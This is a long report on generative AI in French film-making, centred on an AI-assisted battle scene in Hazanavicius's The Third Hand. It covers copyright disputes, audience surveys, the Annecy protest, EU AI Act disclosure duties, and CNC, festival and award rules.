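Film-makers can rarely prove that an AI company used their work, because few companies publish a list of their training material. The Assemblée nationale has examined a bill that would presume AI providers used protected cultural works unless the companies prove otherwise. Four organisations of French directors and producers jointly condemned the bill's obstruction in parliament, as reported in Le Film français' *PPL IA : Les organisations du cinéma s'insurgent également contre le blocage parlementaire*. Much of the French film industry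 therefore regards the question as unsettled, whatever individual productions decide.

Kassovitz rejects the idea of paying film-makers, himself included, when AI models learn from their work. "In La Haine I stole shots from Scorsese," he told Pennington, adding that Scorsese stole from Kurosawa, who stole from Eisenstein. The scene in which Vincent Cassel points his hand like a gun at a mirror comes from *Taxi Driver*. "The only limit is my taste," Kassovitz said. For him, authorship is what matters, meaning what a film-maker intends and is willing to accept from the machine.

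This is a good defence of borrowing a style, since no director owns the idea of filming a charge from inside the trench, and Hazanavicius built *The Artist* on the conventions of silent Hollywood. It is weaker as a defence of AI training, because Kassovitz restaged one scene with his own actor, whereas an AI company copies enormous numbers of complete works and sells a product made with them. If Hazanavicius planned every shot of the battle and rejected hundreds of versions, he is clearly its author, but he could still owe something to the people whose films trained the model.

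Kassovitz does want limits, and would sue anyone who made a bad new version of *La Haine* without asking him, because "theft is theft with or without AI". His position is consistent if a finished film can be theft but training a model on existing films cannot. Rights holders would reply that they also want to be asked, but before their films are used for training. His hopes for the future strengthen their case, since he would like to see models trained only on millions of hours of film, most of which other people own.

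A licence would meet much of the objection. According to Loupia, the French commission that oversees copyright societies has recommended that seven of them, including the music society Sacem, agree on common principles for their first licences with AI companies. The producers of *The Third Hand* could also say which software they used and whether its maker paid for the training material, but so far they have done neither.

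Performers are also concerned that AI can imitate a person's face or voice. The Human Consent Foundation, a charity co-founded by the actress Cate Blanchett, launched a database in June 2026 where people can record how AI systems may use their likeness, Фильм Про reports. Consent could matter in a battle scene if the software turned 30 extras into several hundred soldiers, because the extras might reasonably ask whether the added soldiers have their faces and whether they agreed to this.

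### One scene or the start of a habit

The director Arthur Harari, who co-wrote *Anatomy of a Fall*, called the use of AI in screenwriting "a very slippery slope" at the Marrakech film festival on 22 November, according to Inquisitr. He compared its appeal to that of phones and said that once people start using it, it becomes very hard not to use it all the time.

Harari also said that he had never used AI in his work, but moments later he described the deepfake tool that let Léa Seydoux kiss herself in *The Unknown*. He evidently distinguishes the tool from AI because a person had programmed and controlled it. "There was always a human involved," he said. But that test excludes very little, since people also choose the shots and judge the results in almost every film that uses AI. He also accepts AI for simple research but wants film-makers to ask, from the writing stage onwards, what the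 essence of their work is, which is a more useful suggestion.

Some film-makers have followed the path Harari describes. Kassovitz began by subscribing to an image generator and asking for a rabbit in a burning forest. He has since paused preparation of his film to set up a studio, hire engineers and train his own tools. Albert Dupontel says that AI is now hard to do without. Neither regrets it, however, and a director who likes a tool and keeps using it is not necessarily addicted. Harari's own film is also a counterexample, at least so far, because he used the tool for one scene that was very difficult to film otherwise.

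Money seems more likely than habit to push film-makers into using more AI. If one war film uses it to finish a battle in two days, financiers may refuse to pay for ten days on the next. Explosives crews and costume makers would get less work, and some would leave the trade, making real battles slower and more expensive to stage. Hazanavicius's use of AI could therefore leave other directors with less choice, even if he remained free to use it as little as he liked.

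Limiting AI to a single scene answers some objections better than others. The objection about training data still applies, because generating one shot requires the same model as generating a whole film. If using that model is wrong, using it for one battle is a smaller wrong of the same kind. The limit matters much more to objections about acting and writing, because a director can generate smoke and distant soldiers without changing the performances or the story. Generating the hero's face would change a performance. The opening of a film is also an unusual place for limited use. This battle has to establish the violence that the rest of the story is about, so it may be closer to Harari's "essence" than its length suggests.

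Paul Schrader, who wrote *Taxi Driver*, is working with the AI studio Fable on hallucinations for his film *The Doors of Perception*, according to Inquisitr. This use suits the technology's faults, because nobody knows what another person's hallucination should look like, and melting hands and shifting faces may even help. But the First World War left photographs, uniforms and graves, so a wrong helmet or an impossible wound could seem careless or disrespectful. The risk is smaller if Hazanavicius has made the battle dreamlike, as he might in a fantasy about a third hand.

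Martin Scorsese proposed an even more limited use of AI, for storyboards, the drawings that directors use to plan their shots. Audiences never see these drawings, but his announcement still caused an outcry, according to franceinfo's *Intelligence artificielle dans le cinéma* (2026). The critics were presumably thinking of storyboard artists' jobs, training data or AI in general, since the images would not appear on screen. Scorsese has urged film-makers to be open to the way cinema evolves, which is reasonable advice but doesn't address storyboard artists' possible loss of income. The episode suggests that a promise to limit the use of AI in *The Third Hand* will not satisfy everyone.

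### The protest at Annecy

The clearest example of an audience rejecting a film with limited AI use is from the Annecy animation festival, where protesters disrupted the world premiere of *Danse Macabre*, an anti-war short by the Dutch director Hisko Hulsing, on 22 June 2026. A "very specific" AI tool accounted for only 5 per cent of the production process, according to Le Film français' *Annecy 2026* (2026).

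Hulsing described the protest to Lang (2026), in *Annecy Defends Hisko Hulsing After AI Screening Protest*. His film was the last in its programme. He said that before it started, about 100 people walked out and some of those who stayed began to boo, so they were not reacting to how the film looked. Many wore matching stickers against generative AI, and he concluded that they had planned the protest.

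Hazanavicius was criticised despite having two common defences of AI use. He had been open about his methods, publishing interviews and a behind-the-scenes video before the premiere. He had also trained the AI models on his own oil paintings, which his team combined with hand-painted artwork and 3D animation. Using his own paintings answers part of the objection about consent, but perhaps not all of it, because artists often make such tools by adapting a larger model that a company has already trained on other people's pictures.

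The figure of 5 per cent may also have been less reassuring than it sounds, because it describes a share of the process. A tool that needs little working time can affect a large share of the images, especially if it is used to give them a painted look. Maraval's eight days, by contrast, sound like more than they are, since the invented 400-second battle would take up less than 7 per cent of a 100-minute film.

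Some of the anger was probably aimed at the festival. Ten days earlier, an open letter had accused it of rolling out the red carpet for an "ecocidal and libertarian" technology, according to an earlier *Annecy 2026* article in Le Film français. The festival's organisers denied this and held a discussion about AI on the Monday of the premiere. Marcel Jean, its artistic director, said he understood the concerns about AI but deplored the protest, which he called a witch hunt.

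Hulsing's main complaint was that "nobody talks about the content of the film". The same could easily happen to Hazanavicius, who has also made an anti-war allegory. But Annecy draws many animators and students whose future work depends on what happens with AI, so its audience's reaction is a poor guide to how ticket buyers will respond to a film with François Civil. Even after the protest, Lang (2026), in *2027 Oscars Short*, profiled the short in November among the contenders for the next Academy Awards.

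### What audiences tell pollsters

Ordinary viewers seem more tolerant of AI effects than the protesters were. For YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025), pollsters questioned 1,106 adult US citizens online between 2 and 5 October 2025. They asked whether it was acceptable or unacceptable for film-makers to use AI in various ways. These are the percentages for the uses closest to the possible versions of Hazanavicius's battle, and for a film made entirely by AI:

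| Use of AI | Acceptable, all adults | Unacceptable, all adults | Acceptable, under 30 | Unacceptable, under 30 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Generating visual effects | 61 | 21 | 49 | 32 |
| Generating all visuals and sound from a human-written script | 33 | 42 | 23 | 55 |
| An AI character in a role normally played by a human | 18 | 65 | 11 | 76 |
| An entire film without human actors or writers | 18 | 63 | 13 | 77 |

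The margin of error is 4 points for the whole sample and roughly 8 for the 282 people under 30. These margins are too small to explain the difference between the youngest group and those aged 65 and over, 74 per cent of whom accepted AI effects.

An AI-generated battle scene could fit more than one row of the table. Smoke and shell bursts are clearly visual effects. A technician would also class generated soldiers as effects, but some viewers might see them as AI characters replacing extras. In the same survey, 53 per cent said that an AI-generated character in a live-action film would make them less interested in watching it, and only 6 per cent said it would make them more interested. A producer who wants to reassure the public should explain whether real people played the soldiers.

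Luminate's *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026) found a similar pattern in Americans' comfort with different uses of AI. For special and visual effects, the share of respondents who were comfortable was 10 percentage points higher than the share who were uncomfortable. About a third were indifferent, so the split was roughly 38 per cent to 28. Respondents disliked digital replicas of actors and wholly synthetic performers most.

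In Luminate's *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content*, people aged 13 to 17 were positive about AI in every medium, while those aged 18 to 24 were far more negative. The gap reached 58 points for films and television written by AI. Students and young adults are therefore the most likely to object, and they will probably include many of Civil's fans.

French opinion is more relevant to *The Third Hand*, but the available figure is less precise because it covers creative work in general, including writing and music. A CNC study published in July 2026 found that 52 per cent of French people took a negative view of AI in creative work (Svoboda, 2026, *CNC : 52 % des Français jugent négativement l'utilisation de l'IA*). Luminate found Americans uncomfortable with most uses of AI in film and television but fairly relaxed about effects, and the French may well feel the same.

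### When people know before they see the film

People often judge a work differently once they learn that AI helped to make it. In a survey by the Pew Research Center, 66 per cent of Americans under 30 said they would like a painting less if they found out that AI had made it. A battle in a film made by hundreds of people is not a close parallel, but anyone who has read Maraval's remark will watch the opening of *The Third Hand* with AI in mind. They may then blame the software for any fault they notice, as some viewers did with *Cliff Booth*.

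Hardly anyone objected when the makers of *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2022) used Runway's software to automate rotoscoping. An article from Duke University suggests that this was partly because the film came out before ChatGPT, when few people knew what generative AI could do, and partly because it had so many visible practical effects. Rotoscoping also only cuts out what a camera has filmed. *How Much AI Will Audiences Accept in Movies and Music?* (Parris, 2026) reports that people "slammed" a later film, the horror film *Late Night With the Devil*, online for even a minimal use of AI.

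Film-makers who don't disclose their use of AI now also take a risk. In August 2026 a 22-year-old viewer of Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* noticed something strange about an animated segment and realised it was AI. He told Cheng (2026), in *Hollywood Is in Love With AI*, that he found it "really off-putting". Roth admitted using generative AI in some scenes and faced heavy criticism on social media. As with *The Third Hand*, only part of the film used AI.

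TheWrap reported that the research firm NRG has advised studios to explain how and why they use AI, and predicts that those who do so clearly will have an advantage. Hulsing's experience shows that explanations will not persuade committed opponents. They might still help with the large group who are indifferent or undecided, particularly if the explanation is that real actors fought in a real trench and AI filled in the horizon. Maraval's remark about saving eight days is a poor substitute because it gives viewers no reason to think that AI made the film better.

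Nobody knows how many people would avoid a film because it used AI. The surveys record what people say, mostly in the United States, and someone who disapproves of AI may still go to see a favourite actor. Box-office figures don't help much yet. *China's $1.5 Million AI-Generated Movie Is A Box Office Disaster* (Loynds, 2026) describes a film that flopped in China while an animated film made for $200 became a hit. But the film that flopped was entirely AI-generated, and films fail for many reasons. A fair test would compare several live-action films of similar size and appeal, some of them known to contain AI scenes, and nobody appears to have published one.

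## Disclosure, festival and award rules for the finished film

So far the public knows about the AI in *The Third Hand* only because Maraval mentioned it. When the film opens in 2027, European law may require its makers to tell audiences about it. They would probably have to disclose the AI if it generated the soldiers, but probably not if it only extended the scenery behind real actors.

### When the European duties began

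Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act contains two duties that matter to film-makers. Companies that supply generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can detect. People and companies that use AI professionally, whom the Act calls deployers, must tell the audience when they show a deepfake.

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. The EU had just amended the Act but postponed only certain duties, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's summary, *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). Suppliers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to add the hidden marks, according to the European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 (2026). Seedance 2.0, released in February, would have qualified if ByteDance offered it in Europe before 2 August. Film-makers got no extra time to disclose deepfakes.

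The film's makers do not have to label deepfakes they made before 2 August 2026. A shot made in July 2026 needs no label, even in a film released in 2027. Filming on *The Third Hand* began on 8 June, and a few generated images may date from those first weeks. But the film was still in post-production in late September, so most of the AI work on the battle was very probably done too late for this exemption. If artists generated a shot in July and reworked it in October, the makers would have trouble claiming the exemption for it.

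### What the law means by a deepfake

In everyday speech, a deepfake is usually a video in which software has swapped somebody's face. The legal definition is wider. It covers content that closely resembles an existing person, other living being, object, place or event and that falsely appears authentic or truthful.

The European Commission reads "existing" broadly, to include anything that could plausibly exist or have existed. A generated French infantryman therefore meets the first three conditions even if he resembles no particular man, and so does a battle that evokes a historical one.

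The last condition is harder to apply to fiction. It takes account of what the audience expects and doesn't require any intention to deceive, and nobody in a cinema thinks that François Civil is really under fire. The guidelines don't exempt all fiction films on that basis, however. Generated backgrounds, special effects and technical processing normally fall outside the definition when they are part of standard film production. Fully generated actors, replicas of real actors, living or dead, de-aging and simulated performances are likely to fall inside it. The reasoning seems to be that cinema-goers know a death on screen is acted but still assume that a real person is acting it.

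The violent hand that grows out of the soldier hero's abdomen would probably be exempt, because the definition excludes images that defy biology and cannot mislead anyone. Nobody has said that AI created the hand, though, and the same reasoning would not cover using AI to change Civil's performance around it.

These readings could change before the release. The guidelines are not legally binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, and the Commission calls them a first interpretation that it will review. A court could also read the rules differently.

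### Generated scenery behind real actors

Suppose that Civil and 30 extras ran through a short trench, and AI supplied the burnt trees, the distant lines and the sky. The European Commission gives nearly the same case as an example of what is not a deepfake, a film in which real actors perform in front of a generated background, such as an invented prairie or the historical buildings of an ancient city. Under Article 50, the makers would not have to notify the audience, either on screen or in the credits.

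The example applies only to actors whom AI has not manipulated. Adjusting the light on a soldier's face to match a generated explosion probably wouldn't require a notice, because the guidelines treat lighting and colour correction as minor changes. Giving him a different expression, or combining two takes as Fincher did in *Cliff Booth*, is riskier because it changes part of the performance. One such shot could require a notice for a film that otherwise needed none.

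As a fantasy about a man with three hands, *The Third Hand* has much more freedom to redesign the battlefield than a documentary would. Viewers expect the places and events in a documentary to be authentic, so an invented view of Verdun could count as a deepfake.

The software supplier has a separate and broader duty. It must mark video in which its system has inserted objects or people in a way that changes the meaning, so a generated shot could contain a hidden mark even though the film needs no visible notice. Under the guidelines, these marks should withstand common alterations, but film shots undergo compositing, colour grading and several rounds of compression, and it is unclear how many marks would survive. If some did, a viewer with the right detector might find AI use that the filmmakers had lawfully not disclosed. The Commission encourages distributors to preserve the marks.

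### Soldiers who never existed

If AI generated the whole attack, including men who fall close to the camera with their faces clearly visible, no actor would have played those men. They would come close to what the guidelines call "fully AI-generated actors", and the filmmakers should expect to disclose them.

The film's makers would have a lighter disclosure duty, which applies to deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. *The Third Hand* should qualify easily. The European Commission counts cinema as art, and its examples include feature films with digital replicas of dead actors. The makers would still have to disclose the deepfakes, but they could do so in a way that does not spoil the film, so they would not have to keep a label in the corner of the picture throughout the battle.

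The timing of the disclosure is more awkward, because viewers must be informed by the time they first see the deepfake, and this battle opens the film. The closing credits would come long after that. A court might accept them, since the guidelines allow for the special nature of artistic works, but a short card before the first shot would be much safer. Hazanavicius could design it to look like a traditional silent-film title card.

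For content that people may join partway through, such as a television broadcast, the Commission wants makers to repeat the notice later where possible. Repeating it would add little here, since a viewer who missed the card would probably have missed much of the battle too. A trailer is a bigger concern because many people will see it months before the film. If it includes the generated soldiers, it would need its own notice. Trailers for fiction films also qualify for the lighter duty.

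Crowd multiplication is the hardest case. A shot might have 30 real men in the foreground and several hundred generated ones in the smoke behind them. Backgrounds are normally exempt, unlike generated actors, but the guidelines do not define when a person is part of the background. A figure a few pixels high is surely scenery, and a man whose terror the audience can read is surely a performer or an imitation of one. Many soldiers in a battle scene would fall between the two.

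The makers would have to judge such shots themselves, allowing for any children or older people in the likely audience, who may be easier to mislead. They would also have a reason to judge in their own favour, because a notice costs almost nothing to make but could put off viewers who are hostile to any use of AI.

### Who must give the notice, and the fines

A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes. On a film, this could be the effects company, the producer or both, depending on who controlled the work. An effects company cannot add a disclosure card to the start of somebody else's film, so a sensible contract would give that task to the producer. Goodfellas would not become a deployer just by selling the finished film.

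The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is the lower of the two. A small production company with a hypothetical turnover of €10 million would risk at most €300,000, half of the €600,000 that eight fewer shooting days might save in the central cost example. National authorities must also consider how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate, so a missing title card would probably cost far less than the maximum. But anyone can file a complaint, including a cinema-goer who notices signs of AI in the film.

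The EU also published a voluntary code of practice on labelling in June 2026. Companies that sign it can show compliance by following it. Others must explain their own method and may receive more questions from the authorities. The explanation would not be difficult for a single film with one short notice.

### Digital copies of actors and extras

The European Commission notes that the makers of a deepfake showing an identifiable living person must also follow data protection law. They need a legal basis for using the person's data and must inform the person about that use. National rules protecting people's images and voices apply too. Labeling the deepfake does not excuse a breach of any of these rules.

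Extras in a multiplied crowd could therefore be entitled to information even if they appear only in the distance, as long as people can recognise them. Data protection law covers only the living, so a soldier modelled on a photograph from 1916 does not raise this problem.

French copyright law protects actors better than extras. The Intellectual Property Code requires a performer's written permission to record a performance, reproduce it or use its images separately from its sound. But its definition of a performer excludes *artistes de complément*, the legal term for extras. Extras rely mainly on their contracts and on the general right to control their own image. Civil would therefore have firmer grounds to object to software changing his performance than an extra would to software copying him to make twenty soldiers.

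Collective agreements could narrow this gap. In a Cannes speech in May 2026, published by the Ministère de la Culture, the culture minister said that such agreements must play their full part in protecting the talents and trades of French cinema. She offered the help of the ministry and the CNC in negotiations, but left the terms to unions and employers. Without waiting for them, a producer could add a clause to each extra's contract that limits the copies to this one battle and sets a date for deleting the data.

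### What the CNC requires

The CNC, which granted *The Third Hand* an advance on receipts, changed its general aid regulations. The new rules date from 14 October and appeared in the Journal officiel, the state's official gazette, on 31 October, according to Satellifacts' *CNC : le RGA intègre les règles d'octroi des aides* (2026).

Two of the changes have little effect on this production. *CNC : aides au doublage et sous-titrage réservées aux humains* (Zast, 2026) reports that since 1 November the CNC has funded dubbing and subtitling only when people do the work, but a silent film has no speech to dub. The CNC also banned the use of AI tools to analyse applications for aid. It had earlier allowed its readers to use them, but reversed this after protests from writers and directors, according to *Interdiction de l’IA dans l’analyse des demandes d’aides du CNC* (Neyton, 2026), a statement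 from the French screenwriters' guild. The ban applies to the agency and its readers, and producers remain free to use AI in their films.

The principle most relevant to the battle comes from the minister's speech, in which she announced that the CNC would not support a work without an author, or one in which AI replaced the creator instead of providing extra tools. She added that this was not a ban on AI in films that receive aid. *The Third Hand* has a novelist, two screenwriters and a director, so it should easily meet this requirement.

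Even a battle full of generated soldiers would probably meet a condition about authorship, because the soldiers would replace extras and stunt performers while Hazanavicius remained the author. Such a condition does little for the people most likely to lose work when a battle takes two days to film. The minister did mention protecting employment, but she expected collective agreements to do that.

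She also said that the CNC had taken transparency measures early on to understand how film-makers use AI. Such measures inform the agency rather than the public, and they depend on what a producer knows when applying. Plans for effects often change during post-production, and *The Third Hand* had its advance by March 2026, three months before filming and well before the new rules.

The conditions may become stricter. Satellifacts' *Encadrement de l’IA par le CNC* (2026) reports that the SACD, a society that represents authors, welcomed the new rules on 4 November but called on the CNC to go further. Stricter rules would be more likely to affect Hazanavicius's next application than an advance he already has.

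### Whether Cannes would take the film

Jordan Ruimy of World of Reel thinks Cannes might place *The Third Hand* out of competition, or that the film might go to another festival, "just to sidestep the backlash". Ruimy called this a guess and cited nobody at Cannes, and also thought the festival was very fond of Hazanavicius.

Arthur Harari's *The Unknown*, which premiered in competition at Cannes in May 2026 according to Inquisitr, is the best evidence against the guess. The scene in which Léa Seydoux kisses herself is a much clearer deepfake under the European Commission's criteria than a generated trench would be, because it simulates part of a leading performance.

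The comparison is limited because it is unclear whether the selectors knew about the tool in the spring. Harari was still explaining it to an audience in November. Selectors will almost certainly know about the use of AI in *The Third Hand*. The subject has also become more sensitive. Newsday (2026) carried an Associated Press report describing AI as the "topic du jour" at the 2026 festival. A selection committee might want to avoid another year of argument about AI, or it might welcome a film that gives people something specific to argue about.

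The festival's decision may not show whether AI affected the film's selection either. *Final Cut*, with its handmade effects, opened the 2022 festival out of competition, so a similar place for *The Third Hand* in 2027 may have nothing to do with AI. Selectors also consider a film's quality, whether it is finished in time and what else is available. The regulations for the 2027 edition will govern the entry of *The Third Hand*, and a festival can set stricter conditions than the law does.

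### Oscars and Césars

In 2026, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences barred AI actors and AI screenplays from winning Oscars, according to Inquisitr. Neither restriction should affect *The Third Hand*, which has human screenwriters and a human leading cast.

For the rest of a film, the Academy had said in April 2025 that using generative AI neither helps nor harms its chances of a nomination. Voters were to consider how central a person was to the creative work. Under those rules, an AI-assisted battle leaves the film eligible but could affect how voters judge it, especially in categories such as visual effects and production design. However, the Academy revises its rules every year and has not yet issued those for the 2028 ceremony, where a film released in 2027 would normally compete.

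Many of the film's crew are more likely to compete for the Césars, France's national film awards, than for the Oscars. The Césars have their own academy and regulations, so the Oscar restrictions do not apply. Dupontel's *See You Up There* won Césars for its costumes and production design, among others. If the designers of *The Third Hand* hope to win similar awards, voters may reasonably want to know which parts of the battlefield they built, which they designed for the software to complete, and which the software more or less invented. That could give the makers a good reason to disclose far more than the law requires.

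### What the makers could keep private

This is how Article 50 and data protection law would probably apply to three possible versions of the battle:

| Version of the battle | Notice to the audience | Duties to people whose faces AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| Generated scenery, real actors left unaltered | None | None arising from AI |
| Real extras multiplied into a crowd | Uncertain, depending on how closely we see the generated men | Information and a legal basis, if people can recognise them |
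| Wholly generated soldiers in close view | A short notice, ideally before the battle | The same, if a soldier resembles an identifiable living person |

Even in the last version, the makers would only have to disclose that AI had generated or altered the images. Article 50 does not oblige them to tell the audience which software they used, who supplied the effects, how many shots involved AI, how many days they spent shooting or what the work cost. Regulators could ask for more detail about the labelling, and the CNC may already have some information about the AI, but neither would normally lead to a public account of how the battle was made.

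Maraval's figures of ten days and two days therefore give the public more information than any notice would, and a notice would not confirm them. If the film opens without a notice, Maraval could still be right about the AI. The makers may have used it only for scenery, or decided that their generated soldiers were far enough away to count as background.
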